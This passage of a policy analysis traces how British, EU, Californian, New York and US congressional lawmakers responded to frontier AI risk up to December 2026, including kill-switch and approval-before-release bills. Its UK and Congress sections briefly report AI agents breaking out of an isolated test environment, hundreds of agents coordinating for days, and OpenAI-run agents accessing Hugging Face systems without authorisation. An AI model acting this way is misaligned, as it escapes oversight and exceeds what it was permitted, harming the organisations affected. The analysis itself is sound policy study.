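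In a statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, made the same point, according to Fortune (2025). This is hard to accept in full given the 2023 remit. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported unease at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. American politics may also have influenced the change, since Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris three days earlier that he was not there to talk about AI safety.

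So security displaced bias, a harm that already had victims, at the institute. Security is a broader and more conventional subject than extinction, and both main parties could support it. The institute has kept its standing since. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that it was the only non-American body with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

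A second window opened in the summer of 2026, when AI agents went beyond their operators' instructions in several tests, including one of the institute's own. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 7 September that one agent had broken out of an isolated test environment and that, in another case, hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He added that existing security practices would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. His account made them look like lapses that better practice could fix. Chatham House, comparing past crises, found that this kind of framing determines whether people see an isolated failure or a larger threat that needs an exceptional response. The government's response included £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a team to handle incidents involving AI agents.

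The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. He used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, and such bills seldom pass without the government's help. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the ban. The government declined to support it.

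Narayan then argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material may be sued by the owners but usually commits no crime.

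In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said he was proud to have banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and promised to legislate on frontier AI "wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) came closest to a plan. Under it, ministers would consider using a cybersecurity bill, and the rules around it, to deal with loss of control and the reporting of near-misses. Attaching a new risk to a bill already under way is one of the less visible ways Kingdon describes for an issue to reach the agenda.

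On 18 November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps, including the lack of any power to obtain a model for testing, require incident reports or halt a release. Later that month Burnham told MPs that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency, and that he wanted members to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027 (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Khan pointed out in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) that Burnham had offered four principles and no commitment to new laws. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that a global agreement needs the United States and China, but President Trump had already dismissed the need for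 international guardrails.

Britain has no frontier AI law, although Labour has had a majority large enough to pass one since 2024. Ministers preferred research, spending and diplomacy, none of which imposed duties on developers.

### The EU: new duties in an old bill

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law. It sorted AI systems by intended use, banning a few, regulating "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants, and leaving most alone. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so the proposal hardly covered the companies that build such models, which are now the AI companies people worry about most.

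Member states had started to add general-purpose systems to the draft AI Act before ChatGPT was released, and the Future of Life Institute had been asking for this since 2021. ChatGPT made this technical gap a political issue. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the makers of foundation models. That September, von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement and called for a global framework for AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

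In November France, Germany and Italy objected, after lobbying by European start-ups, and proposed that model makers follow codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a compromise in December. All makers of general-purpose models must document them, but only makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would pass that total in about twelve days. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

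The EU's rules on frontier models passed partly because of the AI Act's timetable. The bill was already far advanced, European elections were due in June 2024, and legislators did not want to lose three years of work over one chapter. The costs also fell mostly on American companies, which have money to lobby in Brussels but few voters in the EU. A separate bill on frontier models would probably have been much harder to pass.

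The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to "society as a whole". A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, narrowed this scope. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final version, in July 2025, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Meta refused to sign. Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright.

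The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Enforcement is only a few months old, so it is too early to tell whether the Commission will use its strongest powers, which include ordering a company to withdraw a model.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk uses, which deal with harms such as biased hiring, by more than a year because the technical standards were not ready. It did not change the dates for the systemic-risk rules. The Act's rules on catastrophe therefore took effect before many of its rules on present harms, the reverse of the order in most American states. A shortage of standards explains the EU's order better than a change in priorities does.

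### California: losing the strongest duties, then regaining one as an option

In 2024 the California legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of their use, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He also asked a panel of experts for advice.

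The panel reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote a second bill, SB 53, around its recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The AP's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025) illustrated the law's purpose with two sudden, easily pictured events, the building of a bioweapon and the shutdown of a bank system. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The Governor of California (2025) also listed whistleblower protections, civil penalties and a yearly review of whether the law needs updating, which is a modest version of the Montreal Protocol's review procedure.

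New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, a common practice in New York. The amendments brought most of the text into line with California's law.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
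| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No, though the version legislators passed had this |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of computing for training, more for repeat offences | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences |

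For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the largest first penalty under SB 1047 would have been $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53. New York also cut its penalties tenfold, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The duty that survived in both states was to disclose information to the government and the public. Companies choose what goes into their safety plans, but may not ignore the plans or make false statements about them. This is close to what Wilson's scheme predicts when costs fall on a few organised firms.

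In September 2026 Newsom signed two more California AI bills. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, provides for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the state must designate the assessors by January 2028 and set up the register by January 2029. Neither law contains SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from McNerney's office, calls the SB 813 framework voluntary. Outside checks therefore returned two years after the veto of SB 1047, but developers may decline them. Unregistered firms will not be allowed to sell the audits that AB 1405 covers, which may give some value to the audits companies do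 buy.

McNerney cited that week's warnings about threats to humanity, and in a statement published in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026), Newsom called for sustained action at every level of government. The warnings can't have produced the bills, because legislators had already passed them. The idea of outside assessment came from Newsom's own panel, more than a year earlier. The veto that ended one bill also created this panel, which supplied the idea for later bills. This is decent evidence for the prediction that attention becomes law where a proposal is already available.

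Chatbot harms took less time to reach law. SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, went from introduction to signature in under nine months of 2025. Newsom signed it two weeks after SB 53, in a package of bills that the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025) presented as child protection. KESQ's *Governor Newsom signs bills on AI, child safety, and antisemitism* notes that the package also raised the penalties for distributing deepfake pornography. SB 243 lets people injured by a chatbot sue, whereas under SB 53 only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, and nobody may be injured until it is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

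### Why the softer tools win votes

Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff offer an explanation for this preference based on partisanship in *How new issues become polarized*. They surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. About two-thirds wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, against 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight, and 8% preferred to let the industry regulate itself.

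The researchers then followed four bills that became law. One, in Idaho in 2019, covered software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Its supporters first talked about racial bias. When opponents objected, the supporters talked about transparency instead and removed a requirement to show that the software was unbiased. The bill then passed unanimously. The bail insurance industry, which such software threatened, had helped write it.

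In 2019 Illinois passed a law with bipartisan support that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race drew Republican opposition. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, after ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes. The state's 2022 law on facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics supported that bill, while the police and schools it would bind were divided or absent.

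Jacobson and her colleagues call the technique that succeeded subsystem shopping, which means attaching a new issue to the established policy field where it meets the least political resistance. Britain did something similar when it moved AI safety into national security. Catastrophic risk also had an advantage over bias because neither party already owned the issue. The evidence is limited, however, since only about 2% of legislators answered the survey, none of them from California or Texas, and it was conducted before ChatGPT's release. The case studies cover only bills that passed, so they can't show how often partisanship killed one. None of the four laws dealt with catastrophic risk, so applying the lesson to SB 53 is an inference, though it helps explain why disclosure rules repeatedly survived when audit and shutdown rules did not.

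### The Take It Down Act

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including deepfakes, and gives websites and apps 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2024. Its best-known advocate was Elliston Berry, a Texan who was 14 when a classmate made fake nude pictures of her and shared them on Snapchat, where they stayed up for months.

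The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote, the House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025, eleven months after its introduction. Even with this support, it had failed once, in December 2024, when negotiators cut both it and the renewal of the pandemic law from a stopgap spending bill.

The questions that are hard to answer about frontier AI were easy to answer for the Take It Down Act. Victims could testify, offenders had acted on purpose, and the remedy took one sentence to explain. The first lady, Melania Trump, campaigned for the bill. Like SB 1047, it placed duties on large technology companies, but Meta, Google and others supported it because they already removed nonconsensual intimate images and could do so faster at little cost. Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would delete lawful material to be safe, and that the bill did little to deter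 false complaints. Their objection concerned a diffuse harm, a slight loss of free expression for many people, and it changed hardly any votes.

### The vote to keep state laws

Congress nearly blocked state frontier AI laws before any of them took effect. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. At least one member who voted for the bill said afterwards that she had not known about the clause. In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it would qualify for budget reconciliation.

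Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first negotiated a shorter ban with exceptions for child safety and for laws that protect performers' voices and likenesses, such as her state's law for musicians. She then decided that the exceptions were too weak and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in moving to strike the whole clause. On 1 July the Senate agreed, 99 to 1. The margin overstates the opposition to the clause, because Cruz himself voted to strike it once its defeat was clear, and the vote came near the end of an all-night session.

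The vote is the best single piece of evidence against the claim that concrete harms crowd out diffuse ones. The most persuasive arguments were about protecting children and musicians, and the right of states to do so. The vote also preserved the states' power to regulate AI, which California and New York used to pass frontier laws within the next six months. In this case, concern about present harms did not displace catastrophic-risk rules and may have saved them. This help was incidental, however, and a narrower clause that exempted protections for children and musicians might have passed. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws proposed such an exemption for child safety.

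### What none of the cases covers

None of these governments made a rule against the concentration of power in a few AI companies or the gradual loss of human influence. Some of the new laws define risk in ways that exclude both. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If AI lowered the pay of 160 million American workers by $10 a year each, they would lose $1.6 billion a year, but the loss would not count because there would be no single incident and no property damage.

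The EU's phrase "society as a whole" is broader, and the Commission could in principle use it to cover diffuse risks. But the code names four risks that companies must assess, which gives them little reason to look for others. The Act's closest protection is its requirement that a person be able to oversee and override a high-risk system. That requirement, which the Commission proposed to delay, protects human judgement in individual decisions, such as those on job applications or benefit claims. An employer could comply in every case and still need fewer people each year.

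The British committee's list of ten gaps does not include concentrated power either, although its members recommended a framework of digital rights. Burnham's first principle, human control "at every level" of AI development, might apply to institutions as well as machines, but he was speaking about AI that builds better AI without human involvement. Competition law may cover some of the power of AI companies, and governments could use tax and labour law to reduce the harm from job losses. Officials working on AI safety have mostly left those subjects to other departments.

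## Case study: Congress after the Hugging Face hack and the Coxon resignation, 2026

While the EU and several US states were bringing frontier AI rules into force, Congress was still arguing over whether to have any. In the second half of 2026 it faced a real incident, then a warning from inside a leading AI company, then an election that gave Democrats control. By 4 December it had passed no law on frontier AI safety, although its members had written much stronger bills than their first one in July.

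### A hack in July, a warning in September

In July, AI agents run by OpenAI accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the bill as a response to the incident. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, Roll Call, 2026).

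California's SB 1047 had included a shutdown duty two years earlier, so Lieu and Moran did not have to invent this remedy in a few days. It is also easier to explain to voters than most ideas in AI policy.

The bill made no visible progress in August, when Congress usually leaves Washington. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, posted his warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender reports that he had worked there for only four months and gave up his equity when he left. Several people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger, who wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

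Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Lieu began promoting his bill again. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee, a panel that the House or Senate sets up for one subject. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, thought regulating AI would be easier than cutting the federal debt, because even the industry wanted it.

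### Four days on the House calendar

By 11 September the House planned to meet on only four more days before the election. That was enough time for its leaders to pass a bill they wanted, the Ratepayer Protection Act on data centres, before leaving Washington until after election day.

The sponsors of the data-centre bill had an unusually direct electoral interest in it. Its two lead backers, the Republican Gabe Evans and the Democrat Kathy Castor, were among their parties' most vulnerable incumbents, as Roll Call noted, and so were many of the 35 Republican co-sponsors. Jon Husted, who led the Senate version, was defending his Ohio seat against Sherrod Brown, who attacked him for his past support of data centres. No member in a close race had a comparable reason to demand a vote on loss of control.

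When reporters asked House Republicans what they planned to do about AI, some pointed to the electricity bill, which did not deal with safety (Michael Gold, 2026, *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs*). This is the best evidence from Congress that passing one AI bill can relieve the pressure to pass another. But it doesn't show that the House would otherwise have voted on safety, because Speaker Mike Johnson opposed new rules on their merits. He argued that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would give China the lead. President Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

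The House also had plenty of drafted bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the floor. One of them would have required advanced AI developers to be transparent, report incidents and accept outside audits. The list seems to omit the data-centre bill, which the House had passed the day before.

### The Senate talks

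The Senate looked more promising. Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee. Two days later the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for more government oversight, and Thune told reporters that he had spoken to Klobuchar that night about a "path forward".

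In *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, said no industry had ever asked him for regulation. But support among AI companies was uneven. In *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, Gold and Wu (2026) described OpenAI as the company most supportive of the Senate talks.

By 15 September Thune was publicly wondering whether the bill would get "any traction". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote, citing the short calendar and other priorities. Republican senators hardly discussed AI at their weekly policy lunch that day. The parties also disagreed about preemption. Cruz wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws,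 while Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposed overriding them with a weak federal standard. She was not part of the negotiations.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent, under which a bill passes at once unless a senator objects, for a smaller measure: a kill switch that companies would control. He said a full AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Kennedy's version kept the popular name of Lieu's bill but dropped the government's power to use the switch. It would help if a company noticed that its system was out of control and wanted to stop it, but not if the company was reluctant to act.

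By contrast, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed on 23 September to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that even Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same danger, would not endorse the ban and preferred "a more measured approach".

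### Three events on 29 September

On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election.

Later that day Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a new safety bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, and given the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected, so the bill went no further. It did not yet have a number, and Warner almost certainly did not expect it to pass that way. But the request put a named senator on record against the bill, which inaction in committee would not have done.

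Trump and Johnson met the heads of Nvidia, Meta, Anthropic and other companies at the White House. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the resulting "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," in which each company took responsibility for developing its own technology safely. The text allowed that "it may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation, although the industry had asked for rules.

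Voluntary promises sometimes become legislation. The data-centre bill would write parts of a White House pledge into law, and the House passed it about six months after technology executives made the pledge. The resulting law may be weak, though, since states would only have to consider the standards.

Trump also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). A week earlier he had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". Sanders and Casar had just used "superintelligence" for the danger they wanted to ban, and the president applied nearly the same word to the industry he wanted to promote. Under the order's wording, a ban on superintelligence could sound like a ban on AI. The new wording also makes congressional attention to the danger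 harder to measure, since a member who mentions "super intelligence" after September may only be following White House usage.

### The case for waiting

Trump's posts contained little argument, but other sceptics gave reasons. Johnson said that if the companies wanted to slow down, "they should". This is a fair challenge to executives who warn about a product while they keep building it. The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, so each may want a rule that binds them all but be unwilling to act first. Johnson's argument would be sound if the companies could trust one another to slow down together.

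The China argument had supporters in both parties. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, worried about a competitive disadvantage. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Yuqing Liu, 2026) also reports that Gallego, in answer, doubted that a government which tightly controls the internet would let AI agents run loose. His doubt is plausible for systems inside China, but it doesn't settle whether Beijing would also slow the research that makes them more powerful.

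The objection is strong against the Sanders–Casar bill but much weaker against Warner's. The Sanders–Casar pause would stop American work with no guarantee that China would follow, although the bill would have the government seek international agreements. Under Warner's bill, a company could give testers access 45 days before release while it finished other preparations, so some releases might not be delayed at all.

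A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Coxon's post was evidence of what AI developers believe, and his former colleagues confirmed it, but it was not evidence that they are right. Legislators who had heard earlier predictions of disaster in other fields had some reason for caution. The hack is a better answer to this objection because it does not depend on anyone's forecast, though a break-in at one company is a long way from human extinction.

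Cruz objected that Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". He wanted a role for "independent judges", much as Anthropic's leaked draft would later require the government to persuade a court. The complaint about haste was reasonable for a bill that Warner had only just brought forward, but it is harder to apply to AI policy as a whole. The Thune–Klobuchar bill built on one that had passed committee in the previous Congress. In 2024, a Senate working group had recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and its safeguards, but the recommendation had little effect.

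Other members did not oppose rules but doubted that Congress could write them. "So you think we're going to get AI done?" asked Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, after listing election security and a budget among the things Congress had failed to finish. The Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) adds that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety had also repeatedly stalled. Children are sympathetic victims, so having identifiable victims is clearly not enough to get a bill passed.

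### Was the resignation a focusing event?

Coxon's resignation meets only some of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. It was sudden, and everyone could read his post at once. But it hurt nobody, concerned the whole human race rather than a definable community, and revealed an opinion more than a new fact. On a strict reading, it was not a focusing event and was closer to James Hansen's 1988 Senate testimony.

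The hack fits the criteria better. It was sudden, harmed an identifiable company, and showed that AI agents could do things their operator had not authorised. It falls short mainly on simultaneous discovery, because a developer can know about such an incident before anyone else. At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey worried that many incidents involving AI agents may never become public.

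Yet the resignation drew a larger reaction than the hack. The hack promptly led to a bill with two sponsors, while Coxon's warning led to demands from dozens of members. The August break and the approaching election may each explain part of the difference. The executives' statements on 12 September also kept the subject in the news, so Coxon's post cannot account for everything after the first few days.

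The hack probably made Congress more receptive to warnings about AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their older AI testing bill in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They wrote that recent incidents of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to computer systems. Warnings of extinction were already widespread in the news by 16 September, but a coalition letter to the Senate that day, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), still named the summer's incidents before the whistleblowers.

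The heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Congress responded with forums and a report. Their support should have carried more weight than the resignation of a researcher four months into the job, but many bills followed the resignation in 2026. The incidents are one likely reason, but AI systems had also become far more capable and the public more worried, so the comparison can't isolate the incidents' effect. O'Donovan's finding that policy windows tend to open after several events probably describes the autumn best.

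The examples that journalists gave of Congress acting in a crisis are less encouraging, because in each one the damage had already begun. The Associated Press pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis, and Solender to the large bipartisan laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii said senators should return before the election if AI caused a "catastrophic event", and otherwise take up the issue afterwards. Congress did wait, which is a poor way to handle a risk whose first full-scale event might be irreversible.

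### After the election

The 30 September hearing, called "Rogue AI", was the first sign that the subject would stay on the agenda after the recess. The hack was its main example. Hawley, who chaired it, said Sam Altman had declined to appear. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems do: "If you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing laws might cover some cases but that criminal law is hard to apply to autonomous systems because it usually requires proof of human intent. The day before, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI over the hack in a California court, which gave the issue a venue that did not depend on Senate leaders. OpenAI said the suit was without merit.

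On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). By December the force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's approach by then as, in effect, approval before release. Trump had called the danger a hoax in mid-September, so this was a large change, and it came without an act of Congress. It is also easy to undo, as the White House directorate for pandemics was in 2018.

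The Democrats' victory in November changed who would set the agenda. Lieu became chair of the House Democratic caucus, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that he still wanted shutdown powers before the old Congress ended. He had also privately proposed a select committee on AI to party leaders. As of September, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to create one.

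A select committee would give AI a permanent forum in Congress, with specialist staff. Some members objected that it would intrude on existing committees. The anonymous Democratic sceptic liked the idea because the panel could "do that work for me". The House created a select committee on climate change in 2019 that could hold hearings and make recommendations but not write bills, and Republicans let it lapse when they won the chamber. An AI committee of that kind could keep attention on the subject high without making legislation more likely.

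The bills that appeared in early December went much further than the summer's. Hashim and colleagues compare three, all of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table lists them beside the earlier proposals.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | What government could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran, July) | Keep the ability to shut their most powerful systems down | Order a shutdown in some emergencies |
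| Kennedy's kill switch (September) | Keep the ability to shut systems down | Nothing further: the company controls the switch |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (before September) | Take part in an Energy Department testing programme | Test for dangers, including loss of control |
| Warner's bill (September) | Write safety plans, report incidents and share models 45 days before release | Set enforceable standards |
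| Sanders–Casar bill (September) | Stop advanced development until rules exist, then seek approval | Ban superintelligence |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Undergo evaluation by independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Admit government evaluators, meet safety standards and pay for unintended harm to others | Block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

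Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act lost Republican support when its text was strengthened. The original version, which she led with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some Democrats and safety campaigners. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally signed on to it, but Trahan says they are still talking. Of the three December proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

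The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would cover unintended actions that a model takes against third parties, which fairly describes the Hugging Face hack. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately. The 18-month wait would be a serious delay for anyone who shares Coxon's timetable. All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed by then.

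### What the bills leave out

Every proposal in the table deals with dangerous models. Most would reduce the risk of loss of control at least a little, but none would directly limit the concentration of power or the gradual loss of human influence. This is partly because the crisis began with a hack by AI agents and a warning about extinction. Both concern systems that escape control, so members wrote rules about testing, shutdown and release.

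A few provisions come close to structural change. Sanders said AI could endanger democratic institutions and the financial system as well as cause a sudden catastrophe, but his remedy was a ban on one kind of system. Stanciuc describes the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as covering civil liberties and labour protections, so its testing programme might at least collect evidence on slower harms. The SAFE AI Act would let the government's AI testing centre require "meaningful human oversight" of frontier development, which could prevent fully automated AI research. This would protect human influence inside a handful of laboratories, but employers in the rest of the economy could go on replacing people with approved models.

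Limiting how fast capabilities grow would probably help more, because it would give schools, courts and labour markets longer to adapt. But the extra time would be a side effect, and it would end if the government decided that faster models were safe.

Warner told the Senate that if it got safety wrong, it might miss workforce and liability questions too, which was a reason to deal with safety first. That order makes sense if a catastrophe is close, but it means that a Congress with time for only one AI law would leave out jobs and the distribution of power.

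### How the predictions held up

Theories of agenda setting predict that attention to slow AI risks falls when other subjects take up officials' time. Barrasso's remarks about the calendar support this in general, but the evidence within AI policy is weaker. The data-centre bill gave House Republicans an alternative to talk about, but the Senate's safety talks ran into trouble over preemption and party agreement in mid-September, before the Senate had voted on data centres. Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, which are known for work on children and consumers, signed the coalition letter of 16 September alongside the Future of Life Institute. The letter asked for frontier standards first and listed chatbot protections for children among the "other important measures". People who fear that extinction crowds out present harms could point to that order,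 but the groups evidently did not see the two as competing.

The Nvidia hearings will be a better test of whether a competing story slows the frontier safety bills. In the first week of December, members of both chambers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of it. Lawmakers planned an intelligence briefing, a session with the commerce secretary on 17 December and probably subpoenas, with more to follow under the Democrats. The story has a named company, a foreign rival and a witness to blame, all of which frontier safety mostly lacks. The two subjects usually belong to different committees, since export controls fall largely to Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs. But they share reporters, leaders' time and the Commerce Department, where all three December bills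 would put their regulator. Members still published two of those bills the same week as the hearings. The committee schedules of 2027 will show whether the hearings slow the bills down.

Sudden events should raise attention quickly, and most of that attention should then fade. The first part of this prediction held up well, but the second is doubtful so far, because members were writing more detailed bills in December than in September. Further incidents, the executives' statements and the election kept bringing attention back to the subject, and nobody has published a count that would show how far ordinary members lost interest. As expected, structural risks stayed near the bottom of the agenda throughout.

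Attention should also lead to laws mainly where someone already had a proposal ready. By early December, however, no safety bill had passed, whether prepared in advance or improvised. The bill that did pass the House had cleared its committee months earlier, which fits this expectation, but so had the eleven that never reached the floor. Preparation seems to be necessary but not sufficient. Kingdon's framework accounts for this because the politics stream was missing. The Speaker and the president opposed legislation, and because leaders control the House floor, their opposition outweighed dozens of supporters.

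Wilson's scheme predicts that binding duties on a few firms will stall or shrink unless a sudden event brings the public in. In September the proposed duties both stalled and shrank, from a government-ordered shutdown to a company's own shutdown switch and then to a voluntary commitment. This happened amid intense publicity, when opposition should have been weakest, and the most visible opponents were politicians rather than the companies, some of which were asking for rules. By December the proposals had grown stronger again, but no one had yet had to vote on them.
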